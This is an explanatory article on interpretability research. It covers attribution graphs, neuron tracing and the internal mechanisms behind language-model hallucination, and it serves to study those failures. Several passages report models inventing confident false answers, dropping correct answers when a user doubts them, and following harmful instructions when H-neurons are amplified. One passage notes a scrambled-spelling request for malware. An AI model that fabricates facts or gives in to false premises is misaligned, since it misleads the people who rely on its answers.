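Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since the researchers left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Still, when the two models' predictions differ this often, the replacement can't be used to explain the original's answers without some correction.

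### Computing the graph for one prompt

The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they calculate the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant. These constants are the error terms. They also record how much each token position draws on each earlier one in the original model, and freeze those attention patterns in the copy. (They do the same for the factors that rescale the residual stream between layers.)

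The corrected copy now gives exactly the same output as the original. This is not evidence that it gets there in the same way, because the error terms make up whatever difference remains. But the corrections do make the influences easy to calculate. With the attention patterns frozen, doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to each later feature. An attribution graph draws that contribution as an edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$, with the value

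$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two, including any route through the frozen attention. Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its total input, and the feature is active if this exceeds a threshold.

The best-known example uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The following table shows a much simplified graph, and all the numbers in it are invented:

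| Source | Activation | Weight | Target | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 4 | 1.5 | Texas | 6 |
| Error term | constant | none | Texas | 2 |
| Texas | 8 | 0.5 | "say Austin" | 4 |
| "say a capital" | 6 | 0.5 | "say Austin" | 3 |
| Dallas | 4 | 0.25 | "say Austin" | 1 |

In this invented graph, which ignores thresholds, the Texas feature gets 6 from Dallas and 2 from the error term, so its activation is 8. The "say Austin" feature, which makes the token "Austin" more likely, also has an activation of 8. Half of that comes from Texas and an eighth comes directly from Dallas. The model therefore mostly uses the two-step route through Texas, but it also uses the shortcut.

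Real graphs are far too big to read this way. The transcoder has on the order of a hundred active features at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output through all possible paths. In the example, we can find a node's influence by multiplying the shares along each path and adding the results. Dallas supplies 6/8 of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 4/8 of the input to "say Austin", so that path contributes 3/8. The direct path adds 1/8, so Dallas has a total influence of 1/2. The error term's influence is 2/8 × 4/8, or 1/8. For this calculation, the researchers ignore whether an influence is positive or negative. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

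Hundreds of nodes can remain, so people read the texts that activate each feature, label it, and combine features with similar roles into "supernodes". One of the features in Haiku's Texas group was active on text about law and government in Texas. It belongs there because only the Texas part of its meaning matters for this prompt. This is a reasonable judgement, but another researcher might group the features differently.

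### Swapping Texas for California

The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by intervening in the original. If Haiku's answer depends on an intermediate step about Texas, replacing the Texas features with California ones should change the answer to Sacramento. If Haiku has only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, the answer should stay the same.

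Suppose, in the invented example, that "say a capital" also contributes 3 to a "say Sacramento" feature, and that each city feature adds its activation to its city's score. Austin then starts with 8 and Sacramento with 3. If these were the only two possible tokens, Austin would have a probability of about 99%. Setting Texas to 0 and California to 8, with a weight of 0.5 from California to "say Sacramento", lowers Austin to 4 and raises Sacramento to 7, which gives Sacramento a probability of about 95%. But if Dallas had contributed 4 directly and Texas only 1, the equivalent swap would have left Austin ahead by 7 to 4.

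Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other interventions also fitted the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

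This is good evidence for the Texas step, because few wrong explanations would predict "Sacramento". But the interventions were less precise than they appear from the arithmetic. The researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. Some swaps that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state needed especially strong activations. Ameisen and colleagues also explain that some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Their interventions hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so a feature's direct effects within that range must match the graph. The changes in the model's output are stronger evidence than this agreement.

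They also checked the graphs across 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agreed perfectly. In another test, they disturbed the original model and the copy in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions). The two models diverged over further layers, so a single edge in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

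### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A developer who has to explain a particular failure can't choose an easier prompt, so for diagnosis the success rate matters more than the quality of the best examples.

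Error terms, the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce, are one reason for the low success rate. The largest transcoder had a normalised squared error of 21.7% in Haiku and 11.5% in the 18-layer model. These errors affect later layers, so they can make up a larger share of a graph. In one example from the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features. The other 39% came from error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretable meaning. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% could be traced back for the same prompt.

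The errors can be worst on the inputs that safety researchers care about most. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for password-stealing malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike its usual training text.

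Freezing attention creates a different gap, because the graph can't explain why the model drew on one part of the prompt and not another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced Haiku's answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. This is correct but useless, because it doesn't explain why the model drew on that option and not the others. Someone investigating a chatbot that misreports its company's refund policy could have the same problem if they need to know why the model used one passage and ignored another.

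Graphs also show only active features, a limitation that matters for hallucination. If a failure occurs because a feature that normally prevents it stayed inactive, the graph won't include that feature unless the researcher already suspects it.

Reading a graph is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that, for a single predicted token, an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Interventions take additional time. An invented citation may be 30 tokens long, and someone has to decide which of those tokens to investigate.

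The result also may not generalise to other prompts. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen, Nanda and colleagues from several organisations, compares a graph to a record of one execution of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers have to compare many prompts.

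Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on their method for safety audits. It can uncover a problem nobody would have noticed from the output, but it also has a significant chance of missing one. Finding nothing wrong in the graphs is therefore only modest evidence that the model is safe.

### Open tools and explanations of attention

At first only Anthropic could trace Haiku, and few outsiders had the tools to repeat the work on other models. In May 2025 the company released an open-source version of its tracing tools. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the release, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the library. Given a model, a set of transcoders for it and a single prompt, the library computes and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling, and lets the user change features in the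 model to test the result. It works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. The website Neuronpedia offers the same analysis without programming, and its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 review.

Several groups have reproduced many of the original findings in small open models, so the findings are unlikely to be specific to Haiku or to Anthropic's software. But circuit-tracer still has the error terms and the frozen attention, and it needs access to a model's weights, so people outside the companies that make closed models can't use it on those models.

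A model computes an attention score for each pair of token positions, and the higher the score, the more one position draws on the other. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic split this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). In the earlier multiple-choice question, the attention scores depended on features that mark an answer as correct, which were active on "1945". When the researchers suppressed these features on the right option and added them to a wrong one, the model's answer shifted as expected. This explains why the model drew on option B, which the earlier graph could not explain.

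The new method uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt. Attention to one position also depends on the attention scores of all the others, and researchers still have to search by hand for the features that reduced attention to the alternatives.

### Tracing neurons instead of features

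If neurons are as interpretable as Cammarata believes, researchers may not need transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated the influence of individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, such as whether "are" or "is" should follow "The parents". They kept the neurons with the most influence and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. It took about as many sparse autoencoder features to do equally well.

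Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers measuring the combined output of an MLP, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. Using each neuron's activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence closed most of the remaining gap.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Tracing identified 257 neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. On most of a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The similarity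 to Haiku is impressive because the two models were studied with different units. However, the researchers knew which groups to look for and chose the 23 neurons by hand, so this is weaker evidence than if they had found the groups without knowing about Haiku.

The two teams disagree about how well neurons work for tracing. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison left out neurons with low activations, and say it should have tested all neurons with the same tracing method. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) reported that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which also suggests that transcoders add less than researchers had assumed. Tracing neurons doesn't require training a transcoder and avoids its reconstruction errors, but it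 still freezes attention, so it doesn't solve the attention problem.

### Automating the labels

The hours of human work have fallen the most. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, to label and group features. The model first describes each feature using texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. It then groups the descriptions into supernodes, and finally merges or removes some of them. Annotating a small graph costs about five cents, and one with almost 600 features about 60 cents.

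They tested this on 100 two-step questions about capitals, using the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In 97 cases, the automated labels included a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped them, and in the third there were no such features. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the labeled features did affect the output.

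*ADAG* (2026), by Arora, Wu and colleagues, automates the same work for neurons. It groups neurons by which words in the prompt drive them and which output tokens they promote or suppress, and a language model then describes each group. To score a description, another model uses it to predict these effects. On the capitals task, automated descriptions of what drives a group did about as well as human ones, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. Automated descriptions of a group's effects on the output did better than human ones, at 0.81 against 0.65.

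Both projects relied heavily on a task whose answer researchers already knew. Checking whether software has found the Texas step is much easier than checking whether it has found the cause of an unexplained failure. When Patel and colleagues tried arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found. A third project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, has so far covered only short factual prompts, and its author makes no claim about adversarial ones.

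Patel and colleagues also searched for mechanisms that nobody had specified in advance. They labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had another model pick the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. One snippet began "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active even though the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features suggest that Gemma was representing the river's name before writing it, but the researchers did not report an intervention to test this.

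## Why a model invents an answer instead of saying it does not know

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, without the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. Haiku continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game, though it had no information about anyone of that name. The guess is a reasonable continuation, since a sentence that begins this way usually ends with a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a definite record of a sports figure with that name.

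Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, naturally leads it to guess. Developers later train the model not to guess when it answers as an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for the mechanism that prevents invented answers, and then for a case in which it fails.

### Declining by default

An attribution graph for the first token of Haiku's apology about Michael Batkin shows sports features pushing Haiku towards naming a sport and a group of "can't answer" features pushing it towards apologising. The "can't answer" features outweighed the sports features. In other texts, they are active when the assistant questions the premise of a question or says that it has too little information.

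The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active in almost any chat between a user and an assistant. This suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which are activated by the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and by a general feature for first names. The "unknown name" features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

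If so, something has to switch off the "can't answer" features when Haiku can answer. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered "Basketball", and this time those features were inactive or weaker. Features for Michael Jordan had activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" ones.

The interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. This is good evidence because few other explanations would predict a confident false answer rather than some other change. The reverse experiment worked less well. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified",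 which suggest uncertainty but aren't refusals. Activating the "unknown name" features in the same question did not make Haiku decline to answer. As in the Dallas experiment, the researchers often needed very strong interventions, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name without the fact

The same features explain a hallucination that nobody induced. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name one.

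In the Batson question, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. Turning the "known answer" features on made Haiku invent a paper. In the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

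A small example with invented numbers shows how a partly familiar name can lead to a false answer. Let $k$ be the activation of the features for familiar names, and let the activation of the "can't answer" features be

$$c = \max(0,\; 10 - 2k)$$

The 10 is the default, and familiarity reduces it. Suppose the model declines whenever $c$ is higher than the score of its best candidate answer, and otherwise gives that answer:

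| Question | Familiarity $k$ | "Can't answer" $c$ | Best candidate's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 6 | 0 | 9 (basketball) | Correct answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | 4 | 2 | 3 (someone else's paper) | False answer |
| A paper by Batson | 0 | 10 | 3 (a plausible title) | Declines |

The best candidate answers for Karpathy and Batson have the same score, so the model has no better evidence for one than for the other. It answers the Karpathy question only because the name is familiar. Reducing $k$ from 4 to 2 would raise $c$ to 6 and make the model decline, as Haiku did.

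With a candidate score of 3, the model switches from declining to answering at $k = 3.5$. If it usually knows a researcher's papers only when $k$ is above 5, it is likely to invent papers for researchers with $k$ between 3.5 and 5. Raising the default from 10 to 13 would move the switch to $k = 5$, but the model would then also decline questions about researchers in that range whose papers it does know. No threshold on familiarity can avoid both errors, because being familiar with a name isn't the same as knowing a particular fact about the person.

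The Karpathy case is one question put to one model, so it shows that hallucinations can arise this way, but not how many do.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar features some months earlier, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

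They scored each feature by the difference between these two rates. For example, a feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To avoid features that worked only for films or only for cities, they judged each feature by its lowest score across the types of name. The best "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The best "known" feature was active on the real versions of these names.

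Next they asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every time. When they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction, it declined much less often. But strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. Steering had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering interventions were large, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

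The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, which Google had not yet taught to decline questions. Chat training therefore seems to have linked the model's existing response to unfamiliar names with a new behaviour, declining to answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their own work supports this finding and describes the circuit in more detail.

The two studies report different effects of these features. In Haiku, "unknown name" features promote an apology. In Gemma, the "unknown" feature also interferes with recall by making later attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) draw less on the name, especially the heads that normally extract facts about it. Both effects could occur in the same model.

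Ferrando and colleagues left out names about which the model got exactly one fact right. This made the two groups easier to separate, but partly familiar names are most likely to cause errors like the Karpathy one.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) directly measured the gap between familiarity and knowledge in four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked each model about 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Even in the smallest model, a probe could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99) before the model generated any text.

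The models' answers were much worse than this suggests. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete and counted the famous athletes for whom a strict grader accepted all five. The counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19 out of 42, from the smallest model to the largest. The small models often identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict grader also penalised some answers for being cut off, but the counts were still only 6, 16, 24 and 33 with a more lenient grader.

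The Bielik models almost never declined to answer, even when asked about invented athletes. Their 2,520 answers included two refusals and one hedged answer. Their activations contained the information that a name was unfamiliar, but this hardly ever led them to decline. Haiku's circuit therefore can't explain why these models hallucinate, since they have almost no refusal behaviour for a familiar name to switch off.

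In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested models from four families. Three of them (Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B) never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each. Only Google's Gemma-4-12B did, so Brzezinka used it for steering. To get a direction for familiarity, Brzezinka subtracted the average activation for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones.

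Pushing against this direction raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing along it lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and Gemma wrote fluent, made-up biographies for them. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often made the text nonsensical. Steering towards familiarity had a much larger effect here than in the earlier Gemma 2 experiments.

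As the threshold example would suggest, the famous athletes that Gemma declined to discuss without steering were mostly those whose names produced the weakest familiarity signal (AUROC 0.96). But among obscure and invented athletes, the signal hardly predicted which questions Gemma would decline (AUROC about 0.6), so something else must also affect the decision.

Brzezinka also computed a second direction from the refusals, at a later layer. Steering against it halved refusals about unfamiliar athletes, but steering along it did not make Gemma decline questions about famous ones. Even the successful experiments don't show that the familiarity direction normally influences whether Gemma answers, because Brzezinka changed the activations at every token and tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it.

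### When recall itself goes wrong

The known-name circuit explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it arrives at one wrong answer instead of another. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies this second problem in three older open models, using about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital city of France is".

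The researchers started from earlier evidence that models recall a fact in two steps. First, MLPs in the lower layers retrieve many facts about the subject, which they call knowledge enrichment. For France, these might include Paris, Europe and wine. Then attention in the upper layers selects the fact the prompt asks for, which they call answer extraction. A model can fail at either step.

To decide which step had failed, the researchers translated each MLP's output at the subject's last token into scores for every token on the model's list. If the correct answer was among the top 1% in at least one layer, they assumed that enrichment had worked and blamed extraction. For Llama-2, which has a list of about 32,000 tokens, this means the top 320. The shares varied a lot between models:

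| Model | Correct answers | Errors from enrichment | Errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J 6B | 27% | 67% | 33% |

These percentages depend on the 1% cut-off and on a translation method that is only approximate, especially in early layers. The researchers therefore also used a version of causal tracing, in which they added noise to the subject until the model preferred the correct answer, then swapped single activations between the wrong run and the corrected one. Lower-layer MLPs mattered most for the errors attributed to enrichment, and upper-layer attention mattered most for those attributed to extraction. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although their exact shares remain uncertain.

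The two kinds of error also differ in the model's outward behavior. In extraction errors, the model associates the subject strongly with the correct answer but even more strongly with the wrong one. These errors are also easier to correct with random noise, which left 45% of them uncorrected, compared with 86% of enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues also say that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the uncertainty they measured was slightly lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76).

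Lindsey and colleagues explain the "can't answer" column of the invented table, and Yu and colleagues explain the candidates' scores. If enrichment fails because the subject is obscure, the name is probably unfamiliar too, and a model with Haiku's circuit has a good chance of declining. An extraction error is more dangerous because the model has retrieved plenty of information about the subject, so the name is likely to be familiar and the "can't answer" features weak. The Karpathy error could be an extraction error, but nobody has checked whether Haiku had retrieved one of his real papers.

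A training experiment supports this difference. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about the subject (associated) from those that do not (unassociated). The researchers trained a Llama model to decline to answer 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations. The model then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had produced associated hallucinations. Training on associated hallucinations raised that second figure only to 33%. The researchers suggest that unassociated hallucinations look alike inside the model, while associated ones look different for each subject and so give the model no common pattern for learning when to decline.

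Yu and colleagues also tried to repair both steps. They trained each model to retrieve more information about the correct answer in its MLPs and to favour it over the wrong answer in its attention. On a set of search-engine questions that Llama-2 had got wrong, this raised accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary training on the correct answers. The model also still answered 95.5% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 82.3% after ordinary training. However, the test questions were rewordings of the training questions. The method taught the model particular facts more effectively, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would invent fewer answers about anything else.

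### Associations that override the question

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the failure to strong associations, but describes it as a conflict that develops from layer to layer. In one example, the words "Elon" and "tech" activated such a strong association with Elon Musk that the model named him instead of Elon Ganor, who is much less famous.

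Their method combines several interpretability tools into a map of the concepts active at each layer and the strength of the links between them. They then calculate what share of the total strength belongs to links that fit the context:

$$\mathrm{DSS} = \frac{\text{strength of the correct links}}{\text{strength of all active links}}$$

If the correct links have a total strength of 2 and the misleading ones 6, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. The researchers track this score through the layers to find the "commitment layer", after which they consider the error inevitable. In one Qwen 3 example, the idea of money began to compete with the correct idea of a river at layer 15, and the model was committed to the wrong answer by layer 28.

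Lower scores went with more hallucinations, with a correlation of −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because deciding which links are correct requires knowing the right answer, and a measure of how strongly a model favours the right answer should be related to how often it gives that answer. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't causally isolated the two competing pathways. Their account is therefore a hypothesis that fits the Karpathy error and the extraction errors but has weaker causal evidence than the other two accounts.

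*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) attributes models' errors about scientists to associations between a person and a particular field, award or institution, which can override a decisive detail in the question. The study used 2,925 questions in which models had to choose between two candidates. If models simply preferred famous names, as the Karpathy and Musk examples might suggest, they should have made more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but they made fewer. One GPT setting had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others, and one Claude setting had 17.4% and 34.2%.

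This doesn't refute the known-name circuit, since the models were choosing between two names, not deciding whether to answer. But it means that a measure of how famous a name is poorly predicts which wrong answer a model gives.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

In the Haiku graph, one group of features promotes an answer and another promotes declining. A model might therefore calculate its confidence separately from its answer. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative, that the same parts of the model produce both.

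Researchers asked eight open models each question 32 times and recorded how often the answer was right. They then trained a probe to predict that proportion from the last layer's activations, and treated its output as the model's confidence. They also ran causal tracing on 100 factual questions, erasing the subject instead of adding noise to it. For each activation they restored, they measured how much of the correct answer's probability and of the confidence predicted by the probe came back.

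If the model's confidence and its probability of answering correctly depend on the same parts of the model, restoring an activation should recover both by the same fraction. Suppose erasing the subject lowers the probability of the correct answer from 80% to 10% and the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring an activation brings the confidence halfway back, to 0.6, the probability should also return halfway, to 45%. In most cases this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in the probability of the correct answer. When the researchers switched off whole layers, the layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for confidence in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, but the relationship was weaker, with a median of 33% of the variation explained.

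The apparent conflict with the Haiku circuit may arise because the methods work at different scales. Teplica and colleagues changed entire residual stream vectors and layers, each of which contains many features. If the features for an answer and for declining are in the same layers, they would look shared in this experiment even though an attribution graph can separate them. The model also may not use the information their probe finds when it decides whether to answer, as the Bielik models illustrate.

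Teplica and colleagues had to exclude questions where the correct answer had a probability of 5% or less, because there was no correct answer to restore. This removed the cases in which a model is confidently wrong, so the study is least informative about the errors that matter most here. They mention that in some of the excluded cases the probe may have been following the path to the wrong answer. If that is common, a model that strongly recalls something false will also appear confident about it, and its confidence will be least useful for detecting these errors.

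### Errors that do not depend on a name

Most of this evidence comes from short questions about people, places and works. Ferrando and colleagues warn that their findings may be specific to factual recall. Yu and colleagues studied only simple prompts and left out cases in which a model contradicts text the user supplied. Teplica and colleagues' preliminary results on simple maths questions suggest a similar overlap between answers and confidence, but do not explain why a model gets a sum wrong.

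A circuit that recognizes known names is unlikely to explain errors that involve no unfamiliar name, such as an incorrect multiplication or the Air Canada chatbot's mistake about refunds. A developer who strengthened the "can't answer" features might reduce invented biographies without fixing either of these failures.

Bhatia and colleagues come closest to covering mistakes about context. In one of their prompts, a speaker at a concert sees a bass and asks whether it is a fish. OLMo 2, an open model, answered yes. The prompt contained the information needed to answer correctly, but the association between "bass" and fish was stronger. That prompt is one sentence long, and the study doesn't establish that the same conflict causes errors with longer documents, such as refund policies or legal contracts.

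### Training that rewards guessing

A circuit explains how a trained model produced a hallucination, but not why training produced a model that works this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers favors guessing. Suppose a model faces 100 questions that it can't answer, and its guesses are right 10% of the time. If a correct answer gets one point, and a wrong answer or declining to answer gets zero, guessing scores 10 and declining scores 0. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores 10 − 90 = −80, while declining still scores 0. Developers who choose models by the first scoring rule will tend to select ones that guess.

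The two explanations are compatible. The incentive explains why models guess so readily, and the circuit explains why Haiku guessed about Karpathy but not about Batson. But they suggest different fixes, since suppressing the "known answer" features changes one trained model, while changing the scoring would affect how developers train and choose later models.

Bhatia and colleagues disagree that rewarded guessing is a sufficient explanation. They consider hallucinations symptoms of deeper failures in the architecture, the basic design that language models share. But they studied trained models, so their maps reflect both training and design, and they can't separate the effects of the two. Brzezinka's comparison suggests that training matters a great deal for whether a model declines to answer. All the models compared have the same general design, and their activations distinguish real names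 from invented ones, but only the Gemma model declined. Even Gemma was selective, refusing 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people in different professions and 3% of the time when asked about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, added on top of the familiarity signal.

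## Detecting hallucination from internal activity and training against it

The Bielik models answered questions about invented athletes even though their activations distinguished those names from real ones. Developers could use this kind of information from activations to flag doubtful claims as a model generates them. They would need a signal that predicts errors, but they would not need to understand the mechanism behind those errors. Researchers have looked for such a signal in small sets of neurons, sparse autoencoder features and whole residual stream vectors.

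### A few neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a very small set of neurons that could predict whether an answer was false. They asked six open models questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and sampled ten answers to each question. To exclude random slips, they kept 1,000 questions that a model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the answer, since a phrase such as "The answer is" is neither true nor false.

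Next they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and fixed vector $w_j$, and $h$ is the output of the whole MLP, the contribution is

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. A neuron that adds a vector of length 2 to an output of length 40 has a contribution of 0.05. The researchers averaged this over the tokens of the answer and fitted a logistic regression, which gives every neuron a weight $\theta_j$ and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

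$$P(\text{false}) = \sigma(\theta_1 c_1 + \dots + \theta_n c_n), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Training finds weights that predict the labels well while keeping $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$ small. This term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The researchers also included the other tokens of each response as negative examples, so a neuron doesn't get a positive weight just for being active throughout a false response. They named the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

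Very few neurons remained, between 0.01 and 0.35 out of every thousand. In Llama-3.1-8B that is about nine neurons out of 459,000. The table shows how often classifiers built on these neurons were right for three of the models, with the results for an equal number of random neurons in brackets:

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
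| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The biomedical scores are impressive because the classifiers were trained only on trivia. But the method isn't reliable for every model, because it failed with Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, the purest kind of hallucination. In the largest Llama, a classifier using a random handful of neurons was right 68% of the time on trivia, so many neurons must carry some information about errors.

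Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They counted how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopted false information from the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or followed a harmful instruction. All four generally became more common as the factor rose, although the rates fluctuated in some models. They concluded that H-neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it.

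If that is right, hallucination and some harmful output have a common cause. However, Gao and colleagues chose the neurons based on how often a model gets ordinary factual questions wrong, which the four tests don't measure. They also concede that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

### Why a good predictor may not be the cause

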